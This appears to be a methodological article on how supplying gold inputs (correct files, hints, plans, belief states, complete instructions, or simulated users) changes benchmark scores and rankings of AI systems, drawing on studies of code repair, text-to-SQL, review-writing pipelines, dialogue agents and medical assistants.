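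In one condition, BM25 chose the files using the text of the report. In the "oracle" condition, the model received the files that the human developers had changed in their fix. Jimenez and colleagues called the oracle condition less realistic, because an engineer may not know in advance which files need changing. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the problems with the oracle files and 1.97% with BM25.

SWE-Llama 13b, a model trained for the task, solved 91 problems with gold files, compared with Claude 2's 110. With BM25 retrieval it solved 0.70%, little more than a third of Claude 2's score. Claude 2 led in both tests, but their scores were similar only with gold files. SWE-Llama was trained on examples that included the relevant files, so it may have been less prepared for the wrong ones.

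The BM25 results also show that distractors can cancel out the benefit of a more thorough search. Raising the prompt limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the right files in the prompt from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Even the right files contain many irrelevant lines. In the gold condition, hiding most of the code that the human fix hadn't touched raised Claude 2's score from 4.8% to 5.9%.

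Coding agents now usually do the search themselves. The agent receives the report and a copy of the project, and it can search the files, edit them and run tests until it settles on a patch. Shi and colleagues tested how much a gold location still helps such an agent, using GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have checked. They also tested the agent on reports they had rewritten to remove direct clues about the location.

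| Information supplied | Solved with the original report, % | Solved with location clues removed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| The right file | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| The right function or class | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| The cause of the bug | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| The function or class, and the cause | 80.0 | 81.4 |

With the original reports, the gold file helped the agent solve four more of the 500 problems. That difference could easily be chance, since each problem was run only once per condition. The agent hardly needed the help, because it opened a file from the reference fix in 99% of its runs without any hint. By contrast, the gold files had more than doubled Claude 2's score.

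An explanation of the cause helped agents more than the location did. A language model wrote these explanations after seeing the human fix, with instructions not to reveal the location or the solution. The explanations are therefore also gold information, and they supply a part of the work that is still hard for agents.

Shi and colleagues ran the gold conditions on only one model, so their results can't show whether a ranking would change, but they did compare programs that predict the location. OrcaLoca put a correct location first for 351 of the 500 bugs and LocAgent did so for 283, although the two programs don't describe locations in equal detail. GPT-5.6 Luna then solved 356 problems with OrcaLoca's suggestions, 360 with LocAgent's and 367 with none. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to prefer the more accurate program. Across two benchmarks, three models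 and six such programs, the suggestions lowered the success rate in 17 of 18 combinations, usually slightly.

A better locator can still help a system that can't search again later. *RGFL* (2026) improved the choice of files in Agentless, which finds the code to change, writes the patch and checks it in a fixed order. The number of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 258 to 279.

Many bugs can also be fixed in more than one place. Shi and colleagues compared successful patches for the same bug on SWE-bench Verified and found that the patches changed different lines in 39% of cases and different files in 12%. Giving an agent the location of the human fix may steer it away from another solution that would have worked.

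### Hints for database queries

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in plain language into a database query in SQL. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, has 12,751 questions about 95 databases. Most of the questions come with a written hint, called "evidence".

In *SEED*, Yun and Lee (2025) describe a question about accounts with "weekly issuance". The database records this as "POPLATEK TYDNE", a Czech phrase that someone asking in English would be unlikely to know. The hint supplies the phrase, so the system can copy it into the query instead of having to find it in the database or its description files. Yun and Lee argue that three of BIRD's four kinds of hint contain information that a system could find there. They also found that 148 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set had no hint and 105 had a wrong one.

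They tested six systems with BIRD's hints, without hints, and with hints from their own program, SEED. SEED searches the database and uses hints for similar questions as examples, but it isn't given the hint for the question it is working on. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the right result. The SEED results are from the version based on GPT-4o.

| System | Human hints | No hints | SEED's hints |
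|---|---|---|---|
| RSL-SQL | 65.8 | 54.5 | 58.3 |
| CHESS, with a step that tests its queries | 63.0 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| CHESS, with a step that selects tables and columns | 60.4 | 49.6 | 54.8 |
| DAIL-SQL | 56.3 | 35.5 | 51.6 |
| CodeS-15B | 55.4 | 44.4 | 56.8 |
| CodeS-7B | 54.8 | 41.9 | 56.5 |

Every system did worse without hints, and the ranking changed. DAIL-SQL scored slightly higher than both CodeS models with human hints, but 8.9 and 6.5 points lower than them without hints. The small lead could be chance, but the deficits are far too large for that. RSL-SQL's 2.7-point lead over the first version of CHESS also disappeared.

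DAIL-SQL lost by far the most, 20.9 points. According to Yun and Lee, CodeS and CHESS both look up values in the database, while DAIL-SQL's strength is in how it selects and arranges examples in its prompt. A system that can look up "POPLATEK TYDNE" itself should lose less without the hint. The results fit this explanation, but the systems also use different language models, and nobody tested the explanation by removing the lookup step.

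SEED's hints changed the ranking again. With human hints, CodeS-15B scored 7.7 points below the first version of CHESS, but with SEED's hints it scored half a point above it. The lead grew to 3.6 points with hints from another version of SEED, based on DeepSeek-R1.

Yun and Lee suspected that CHESS's developers had fitted its prompts to the style of the human hints. SEED's hints, unlike the human ones, often included instructions for joining tables. When Yun and Lee removed these instructions from the DeepSeek-R1 version, CHESS gained 1.4 points and CodeS-15B lost 1.3. Both changes are small, but in the direction Yun and Lee had predicted. A ranking with BIRD's own hints may therefore partly reflect how well each system is adapted to the way BIRD's annotators write.

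### When users already have the gold information

Users sometimes supply the same information that the evaluator did. A developer may name the faulty file when asking for a fix, and a lawyer may attach the contract they are asking about. In such cases, a test that provides the gold file or document is closer to real use than one that requires the system to search for it.

*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes almost perfect localization as realistic for files but much harder for individual lines. A developer who can point to the exact faulty lines has usually done much of the diagnosis. kPAR's 22 fixes when given the right file are therefore a better guide to its everyday performance than its 36 fixes when given the right lines.

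Many ordinary bug reports give partial information about the code location, such as an error message or the name of a function. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether the location in a test was gold, predicted by a program, found by the system's own search or missing. It also points out that the text of a report and the failing tests are evidence about the location. Removing such clues from the reports lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 5 points.

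A company can write down what the codes in its database mean, much as BIRD's annotators did. But the annotators wrote each hint for a particular question, so the system rarely had to work out which definitions were relevant. A company's list might have hundreds of entries, and the system would have to find "POPLATEK TYDNE" among them. An evaluator testing a system for that company should supply the whole list.

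## What tests with gold inputs are good for

In the appendix with SimpleTOD's gold-state scores, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues write that only their end-to-end settings "evaluate the full system together". A company deciding whether to launch a booking system needs that kind of test. Its engineers also need to know what to repair, and they can't learn that from a single score for the whole system.

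### The better writer in the losing system

A full-system score can even make the worse component look better. In the earlier example from Han and colleagues, writing module A scores 0.8 times the share of papers it receives, and module B scores 0.5 times the share it receives. A's system still scores lower, at 0.16 to B's 0.20, because its search finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%. If both modules receive the same half of the papers, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.25.

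More test cases would not correct the first comparison, because A's search falls short every time. Someone buying a finished system should still choose B's, but someone who already has a good search program and only needs a writer should choose A's.

Han and colleagues call the difference between two modules with the same input the controlled difference. Here it is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 in A's favor, while the observed difference between the full systems is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04. Their theorem limits how far apart these two numbers can be. When the evaluator scores both modules' outputs directly and in the same way, it reads

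|observed difference − controlled difference| ≤ L_A × d_A + L_B × d_B.

Here d_A is the distance between the input that A gets in its own system and the common input, and L_A is the most that A's score can change per unit of change in its input. The terms for B work the same way. With half of the papers as the common input, A's own input is 0.3 away and B's is 0.1 away, so the bound is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.29.

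The actual discrepancy is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. This is below the bound, which allows for the worst case, in which unequal inputs raise one score and lower the other. In this example both writers received too few papers, so both scores fell. A lost 0.24 and B lost 0.05, a difference of 0.19.

The general version also covers modules whose output passes through later steps before anyone scores it:

s × [c × (L_A × d_A + L_B × d_B + j_A + j_B) + m_A + m_B] + p.

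The factors c and s are upper limits on how much the later steps and the scoring can magnify a difference. The j terms allow for sudden jumps, for instance when a module keeps only the first ten results. The m terms cover differences between the two systems' later steps, and p covers anything else that differs, such as the computing budget. In the proof, Han and colleagues move each system from its own conditions to the common ones, changing first the later steps and then the input. They bound how much each change can shift the score and add up the bounds. The argument requires everything upstream that affects the result to be part of the input or the same for both systems, so it would fail for a writer that ran its own hidden search.

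### Seven pipelines that write literature reviews

Han and colleagues check the bound before they look at any scores. If it exceeds a tolerance they fixed in advance, they do not compare the two systems. Otherwise, they rank the systems only if the observed difference exceeds the bound and the sampling uncertainty combined. In the example, the difference of 0.04 is far below the bound of 0.29, so no amount of testing would justify ranking the writers.

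An ordinary statistical analysis compared the seven published biomedical review pipelines on 50 tasks. After correcting for related topics and for the number of comparisons, it found a winner in 14 of the 21 pairs. The top-ranked pipeline, LiRA, was the only one that had received the target review's bibliography.

The new procedure rejected 11 of the 21 pairs, including 7 of the 14 in which the ordinary analysis had found a winner. Six of the rejected pairs involved DR-Tulu, which runs on a different language model from the others. The other five compared LiRA with pipelines that had found their own papers. The distance between those pipelines' papers and the bibliography was 0.94 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. For AutoSurvey, one of the five, the bound was about 0.72, compared with a typical tolerance of 0.21. The remaining ten pairs had matching inputs, and seven of them had a clear winner.

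A refusal doesn't mean that the ranking was wrong, because the bound is very loose in practice. When the researchers gave the writing modules of six pipelines the same papers and outline, the median distortion was 0.060 and the median bound was 0.955. In 44% of cases the bound was at least 1, which rules out nothing on this scale.

A test with equal inputs showed that LiRA's first place had depended on what it was given. When five of the pipelines all received the bibliography, LiRA scored 0.484 and came fourth, behind SurveyG at 0.516. Only one of the ten pairwise differences between these pipelines was large enough to certify, so LiRA may still be as good as the others.

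Giving writers equal inputs still doesn't show which one uses them best. When Han and colleagues ran AutoSurvey's writing module with no papers at all, its scores rose on three of four measures, by 0.044 for synthesis, 0.061 for reasoning and 0.114 for form. The scores measure agreement with a human review, and a language model can apparently achieve much of that agreement from memory. Real writers are therefore quite unlike A and B, which score zero without papers.

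Comparing results with and without a supplied bibliography helped the researchers repair their own agent, SCRIBE. With the bibliography, no published pipeline was reliably better than SCRIBE on any measure. When SCRIBE had to search for papers itself, it was clearly worse only on retrieval. It found 50 papers per task, compared with 109 in the supplied list, and its reports shrank from 3,947 words to 2,644. A new search program raised its retrieval score from 0.156 to 0.335, level with the best published pipeline. An end-to-end score alone would have placed SCRIBE in the middle of the field without showing that retrieval was the problem.

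### Replacing one stage with gold

Researchers have three main ways to find out which component is responsible for a result.

| Design | What the evaluator needs | What the test measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold replacement | Correct outputs for one stage | Change in the final score when that stage is perfect | A later stage can hide the benefit, and a real repair won't be perfect |
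| Crossing | Several versions of each component that can work together | Final score of every combination | Incompatible formats can look like weak components, and the combinations multiply |
| Error injection | Correct outputs and realistic mistakes | Loss in the final score at each error rate | Inserted mistakes may differ from real ones or fall on different cases |

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applies the first design to a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises. A language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the photograph, and a reranker picks the caption that fits best. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked workers to judge the final captions.

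| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions, % |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Visual detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained from correcting everything, so on average the corrections hardly depended on one another.

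For some individual photographs, correcting the detector's output made the caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers deleted "computer", the language model wrote a worse caption, about a person, because it gave a teddy bear with glasses too low a probability. Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop could easily be chance, but Nushi and colleagues found that some of the failures had the same cause, because the language model couldn't form a sensible sentence with the corrected word.

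The result also depends on what counts as a correction. For the language model, workers could only delete captions that were clumsy or made no sense, not write better ones, so the gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of what a much better language model would achieve. For the reranker, workers chose the final caption from the system's ten best, which gives a ceiling that a program would probably fall short of. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better components. The method only works if people can read and correct what passes between the components.

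### When a gold replacement changes nothing

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, argues that a gain from gold replacement identifies a bottleneck, but that the absence of a gain doesn't settle whether the component is one. The test case was an agent that invests in a simulated market. One component estimates whether the market is rising, stagnating or in crisis, and the next generates scenarios for future returns. The measure was the Sharpe ratio, average return divided by volatility.

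Telling the scenario generator the true state of the market changed the ratio by 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153, even though the estimator was missing most crises. The generator was failing to use much of the information it received, so this result doesn't show that the estimator is good enough. Even with the true state, the generator's scenarios reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between a rising market and a crisis. Replacing them with scenarios drawn from past returns in the same market state raised the ratio by 0.68. Nobody tested whether a better estimator would help once the generator was repaired, so Alzahrani describes the estimator's importance as unresolved.

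The same caution applies to *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents wrote the software for an experiment on fruit flies. In such experiments, scientists switch on selected nerve cells with light and film the flies. The analysis has seven stages, from tracking each fly in the video to a statistical test of whether the light changed how long each foot stays on the ground.

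The agents wrote the last stage either as a separate task or as part of the whole pipeline. The table shows that stage's average score over three trials, where 1 is a pass.

| How the agent built the last stage | Input to the last stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate task | Gold | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Within the whole pipeline | Gold from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Within the whole pipeline | Own, but starting from gold tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
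| Within the whole pipeline | Own | 0.47 | 0.30 |

No agent passed the tracking stage in any trial, which made tracking a likely cause of failures in the last stage. But the last stage still failed in all six trials when it was given correct tracks. Tracking errors could still be part of the problem, because the stage that detects the flies' steps also failed, and its errors would have spoiled the result even with correct tracks. When gold outputs were supplied for every earlier stage, Claude Code passed the last stage in two trials out of three, and Codex passed it in one.

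Bad inputs explain most of Claude Code's drop in score, since gold inputs recovered 0.47 of the 0.53 it lost between the first row and the last. Horstmann and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.06 to weaker code in the last stage itself, but that amounts to one failed trial.

The researchers could score some stages independently of earlier errors, and these stages give better evidence that the agents wrote worse code in the longer task. On one of them, which locates 21 points on each fly's body, Claude Code averaged 1.38 when the stage was a separate task and 0.70 when it was part of the whole pipeline. Across six runs of the whole pipeline with detailed instructions, nearly half of the model files that the agents submitted for two of these stages were in the wrong format and couldn't be evaluated. A gold-input score for a stage that an agent wrote separately is therefore too optimistic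 here, both because the inputs are correct and because the agent writes a worse component when it has to build the whole pipeline.

### A gold plan for a support agent

An evaluator can also supply a plan. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, tested agents that help phone customers with problems such as a lost data connection. Some repairs are in the company's database and some are on the customer's phone, where the agent has to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, for example. A language model played the customer and operated a simulated phone. Each agent attempted 114 tasks four times under three conditions:

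- In the default condition, the agent works out the solution and guides the customer through it.
- In the no-user condition, the agent gets a written summary of the problem and operates everything itself, including the phone.
- In the gold-plan condition, the agent gets the full list of actions that solve the problem but still has to guide the customer.

The gold plan helped both models compared this way, and it helped o4-mini more than gpt-4.1. Barres and colleagues infer that o4-mini makes better use of the plan, but it might instead have had more trouble making its own plans. The difference between the two conditions would fit either explanation. Going from the no-user condition to the default lowered success by 18% for gpt-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coordinating with a customer. In tasks with many steps, though, the agents often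 failed even without a customer, so coordination was only part of the problem.

The gold plan also reversed a ranking of two instruction manuals. A version with step-by-step workflows gave slightly better results than the original in the default condition, but worse results when the agent had the gold plan. Barres and colleagues suspect that the extra workflow confused agents that already had a complete solution. A developer who compared the manuals using gold plans would have chosen the one that works slightly less well in ordinary use.

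*LUMINA* (2026) separates an agent's difficulties further. Its evaluators can supply a gold plan, a gold record of the current state, or both, and they can also delete the earlier history from the prompt. They delete the history only when they supply the state, because otherwise the agent couldn't know the current state. This leaves six of the eight possible combinations.

### Crossing two searches with two writers

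The second design needs no gold information. An evaluator takes the upstream components and the downstream components of two or more systems and runs every combination end-to-end. For the two literature-review systems, the scores would be:

| | A's search, finds 20% | B's search, finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A's writer | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| B's writer | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Writer A is better with either search program, but the original comparison of 0.16 with 0.20 hid this. Neither developer had built the best combination, which scored 0.32.

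The two components also interact, meaning that the gain from one depends on the other. The better writer adds 0.06 with the weak search and 0.12 with the strong one. Suppose a team starts with the worst combination, at 0.10, and ends with the best, for a total gain of 0.22. If it replaces the writer first, the writer adds 0.06 and the search then adds 0.16. If it replaces the search first, the search adds 0.10 and the writer adds 0.12. The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when both change:

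0.32 − 0.16 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.06.

This 0.06 comes from the two components together, so any way of dividing it between them is a convention. The most common is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a component's contribution over all the orders in which the team could have made the changes. Here the Shapley value is 0.09 for the writer and 0.13 for the search.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, calculate Shapley values for four modules of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They start with the small model Llama-3-8B in all four and substitute a stronger model in every combination of modules, which takes 16 tests and would take 1,024 with ten modules.

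A component's average effect over all combinations can also be far from its effect in the system someone uses. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 ways of switching five parts of an agent on or off. On a set of arithmetic problems, the planning component had an average contribution of −5.7 points, but adding it to the other four lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 42% to 24%. The best combination used only tools, reasoning and reflection, and reached 43%. These figures are rough because each combination was tested on 100 questions, but the 18-point loss is large enough to be convincing.

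Interactions can be much stronger than in the literature-review example. Among the sixteen dialogue systems, the hand-written policy beat LaRL by 33 points with one source of belief states and lost by 13 with another. Testing with only one of those sources would have shown a clear winner that was the worse policy with the other source.

Studies that pair different planners with different executors, the components that carry out a plan, have given mixed results. *PEAR* (2025) found that the planner mattered more. With Gemini-2.0-flash as planner, the system scored only about 30% whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini-2.5-flash. With a strong planner, the choice of executor made less difference. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested all nine pairings of three models on web tasks and found that mixed pairs generally did better than pairs that used one model for both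 jobs. Developers who test each model only with itself, as most benchmarks do, will not find these better pairs.

Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data because it combines four scores. If the scores have independent errors of the same size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score. Alzahrani tested every combination of three parts of the scenario generator's output, with each part either generated or taken from clean history. Taking two of the parts from clean history together clearly helped, but six runs per combination were too few to tell how much of the benefit came from their interaction.

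### Injecting errors at a chosen rate

Gold replacement shows how well a system would score with perfect inputs, but most teams can only hope for better ones. Error injection shows how the system would score with inputs that are better than its current ones but still imperfect. The evaluator starts with correct inputs, replaces a chosen share of them with mistakes, and records the final score at each share. The speech experiments that added noise to recordings worked this way and showed at which noise levels one model overtook another.

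In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into teams of language-model agents that answer questions together. They ran each question once with the error and once without it, under otherwise identical conditions, and gave the error either to one agent or to all agents that read the shared input. They organised the teams in six ways, including a chain, a debate and a vote. Testing every team with and without errors can show whether the team that does best on clean inputs also does best on inputs with errors.

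Yu and colleagues also tried to predict a team's response from separate measurements of its members. If one agent passes on 60% of a discrepancy in its input, and the next agent passes on half of what it gets, then 30% should reach the end. Their model does this calculation for several kinds of error and for branching teams. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. The model predicts how much the content of the final answer changes, not whether the answer becomes wrong.

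The effect of an injected error depends on where it is inserted. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) altered numbers in a language model's written solutions to arithmetic problems. An error in the second of four steps lowered accuracy by 14.64%, and one in the last step lowered it by 51.69%. The paper suggests that models become committed to their reasoning as they approach the answer. A simpler explanation is that after the last step, the model has no further steps in which to notice the mistake. Either way, a single figure for "robustness to errors" would depend on which step the experimenter chose.

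Real upstream errors also tend to fall on hard cases, where the downstream component might have failed anyway. Errors inserted at random fall on easy cases too, which can make the component look more fragile than it is in use. An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting the upstream component's mistakes and inserting them in the cases where they occurred. Inserting all of them reproduces the end-to-end result, and inserting only some estimates how much a partial repair would help.

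All of these designs require someone to interfere with a running system. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what an agent produced in an ordinary run. The agents turn a business request, such as one for a production schedule, into a mathematical model, then code, then a report. The evaluators score each part and check whether the code matches the model and the report matches the code. This can reveal that an agent dropped a constraint when turning the model into code, even when the final schedule looks reasonable. But to measure how much the missing constraint affected the schedule, the evaluators would have to restore it and run the code again.

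### Whether only end-to-end tests describe a full system

The claim by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues is right about performance. DAMD looked clearly better than SimpleTOD with gold states, but a company that chose DAMD on that basis would probably have ended up with the weaker system. The neuroscience agents passed several stages separately, but neither produced a working pipeline.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues write that the lead of a rival system, DAMD, with gold states "simply highlights the importance of end-to-end evaluation". The lead is also evidence about DAMD, whose later steps may be the better ones to build on for someone who has a more accurate tracker. The end-to-end scores, in which DAMD trails, don't show this.

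The gold-state scores also can't show whether DAMD's tracker or its later steps caused the larger loss. Testing each system's tracker with each system's later steps would help, and every combination would produce its own states. End-to-end evaluation can therefore answer questions about components if researchers test several versions of a system, but published comparisons usually contain one score per system. A team that can't exchange components may have to rely on gold inputs to decide what to repair. It should then run the repaired system end-to-end, because the gain from a perfect component doesn't predict the gain from an improved one.

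## Simulated users, real users and claims about deployment

A test can run the software end to end, without gold states, actions or history, and still give it gold information through the user's request or replies. A benchmark question usually contains every fact needed for the answer, because its author knew which facts mattered. A patient with a headache often doesn't know which facts matter, so a working system has to ask. A test that provides a complete case description skips this step, much as one that provides a gold belief state skips the tracker. A test with a simulated user can skip it too, if that user volunteers every detail and never misunderstands a reply.

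### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split requests across several messages to measure how much a complete request helps. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The hourly rate, the target and the melting follow in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation.

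The study tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, such as writing code, calling tools and summarising documents, with ten runs of each instruction. On average, scores were 39% lower when the facts came one at a time than when they came all at once.

Splitting an instruction could also have lost some of its meaning. To check this, the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message. The models then kept 95.1% of their original scores, so most of the loss came from spreading the facts over several turns. The simulated user and the scoring programs also made errors, but in a manual check these affected fewer than 5% of conversations and disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

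The models tended to answer before they had enough facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own earlier answers. A final message that repeated every fact raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same facts as a list with no conversation before them, so the earlier turns were still lowering its score. Results also became much less predictable. The difference between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, while its good runs got only 16% worse.

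Some models changed places:

| Models compared | Task | Scores with the complete instruction | Scores with facts revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 | Average of all six | 78.1 and 76.2 | 47.3 and 49.0 |
| o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code | 86.4 and 78.0 | 53.0 and 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B | Tool calls | 97.8 and 95.0 | 36.3 and 71.0 |

Fifteen models make 105 pairs on each task, so chance alone would reverse the order within a few pairs, but it would not produce a deficit of 34.7 points. As in several earlier comparisons, though, the two models scored nearly the same with gold information, and the large difference appeared only without it.

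Laban and Hayashi believe that real conversations would go worse than their simulated ones, since their simulated user always reveals everything eventually and never gives up. That is plausible, but a real user can also object to a wrong answer or mention three facts at once. Splitting an instruction into just two pieces clearly reduced performance in the two models they tested this way.

### Newer models, and systems that search

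*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and still found the effect. All five scored lower when instructions came gradually, by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and up to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna when they came gradually.

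These losses look smaller than the original ones, but newer models can't fully explain the difference. Both studies included GPT-4o, which lost about 28 points in the first and 19.3 in the second. The second study used different sampling settings, which may have made its test milder.

Li and colleagues also replaced each model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. This raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls, where the earlier replies were a source of errors, but fell by 13.3 points on code, where the earlier drafts were apparently worth keeping.

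When a user reveals a question gradually, it affects what a retrieval system searches for as well as how it answers. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. When each search used all the user's messages so far, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma-4-31B with complete questions, but the two scored the same when the clues came gradually. HippoRAG2 lost more points than any other search method but still scored highest.

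Their control for wording gave a different result from Laban and Hayashi's. BM25, the word-matching method, lost 11.7 points when the clues arrived together as a list, then regained 5.2 when they arrived over several turns and it could search repeatedly. Much of the loss came from the new wording, but a developer who saw only the net drop of 6.5 points would have blamed the conversation.

### People describing a medical problem

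Bean, Payne and colleagues tested LLMs with real users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, ten in all, and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

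When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases, clearly more often than the people using a model, and chose the right level of care about as often as they did. The main figures are the same in the preprint and the published version.

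Participants left out symptoms that the scenario had given them. One participant with a gallstone scenario mentioned severe stomach pain, vomiting and a takeaway meal but not exactly where it hurt, and the model suggested indigestion. Participants also left relevant conditions that the models had named out of their final answers. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants' final answers included one only about half as often. The models often listed several possibilities, and participants had no good way to choose among them.

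From these figures, we can roughly divide the loss into two parts. If GPT-4o's accuracy with the full scenario was close to the average, about 29 points were lost before it named a relevant condition. At least 31 more were lost between its replies and the participants' answers. A model that asks better questions could recover some of the first loss, but recovering the second would require clearer advice.

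Simulated patients would have hidden much of the problem, because language models playing the participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The human participants were healthy people acting out a written scenario, so the results may not carry over to people who are really ill, who know more about their symptoms and have more reason to be careful. The models are also old by now. A newer model may do better with people, but a higher score on full case descriptions would be weak evidence of that, because the old models already scored 94.9% on them.

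*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder, and patients wrote them in reply to someone other than these models, so these results can't replace a trial with users.

### Simulated customers and human ones

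Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with people. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

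The simulated customers were more cooperative than the human ones. They gave more details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to try another approach politely. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. In a small trial, prompting a simulator to behave more like a person brought some of its habits closer to human ones but made its success rates a worse match.

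For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With Americans the average was 45.2%, but errors in both directions had partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

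Selection partly explains the first of these errors. A task that fails five times out of five might succeed on the sixth, so a second batch of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero as well. Selection can't easily explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks, although there were only three of them.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. A single simulated customer can't reveal such a gap. There is also no single simulated result to compare with, because the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer.

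Both studies measured levels of success, and each relied mainly on one agent, so neither can show whether people and simulators would rank several agents differently.

### Whether people rank the systems in the same order

The evidence is mixed on whether simulated and real users produce the same rankings of systems. In the 2020 study of sixteen dialogue systems, one pair clearly swapped ranks when people replaced the simulated user. More recent studies find broadly similar rankings, with some differences.

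In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with mathematics or writing. They compared people's ratings with ratings from simulated conversations, grouping each assistant's results by problem difficulty or document type. With a plain simulated user, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of the person it was imitating, including their message length and how they gave feedback.

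Those profiles came from the same human conversations the simulator was supposed to reproduce. They are gold information about the user, and they may also reflect the assistant's behavior, since someone who is getting poor help might write differently. A developer testing a new assistant doesn't yet have human conversations with it from which to build profiles. Dou and colleagues later reused a fixed set of profiles for 18 assistants, which is fairer, but the correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 don't come from that test.

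In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle people's emotions, the rankings from two simulators correlated at 0.93 with each other but only at 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. Two models from the middle of both simulated rankings came first and second in the human ranking, while Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 dropped several places. Two simulators can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't replace a check with people.

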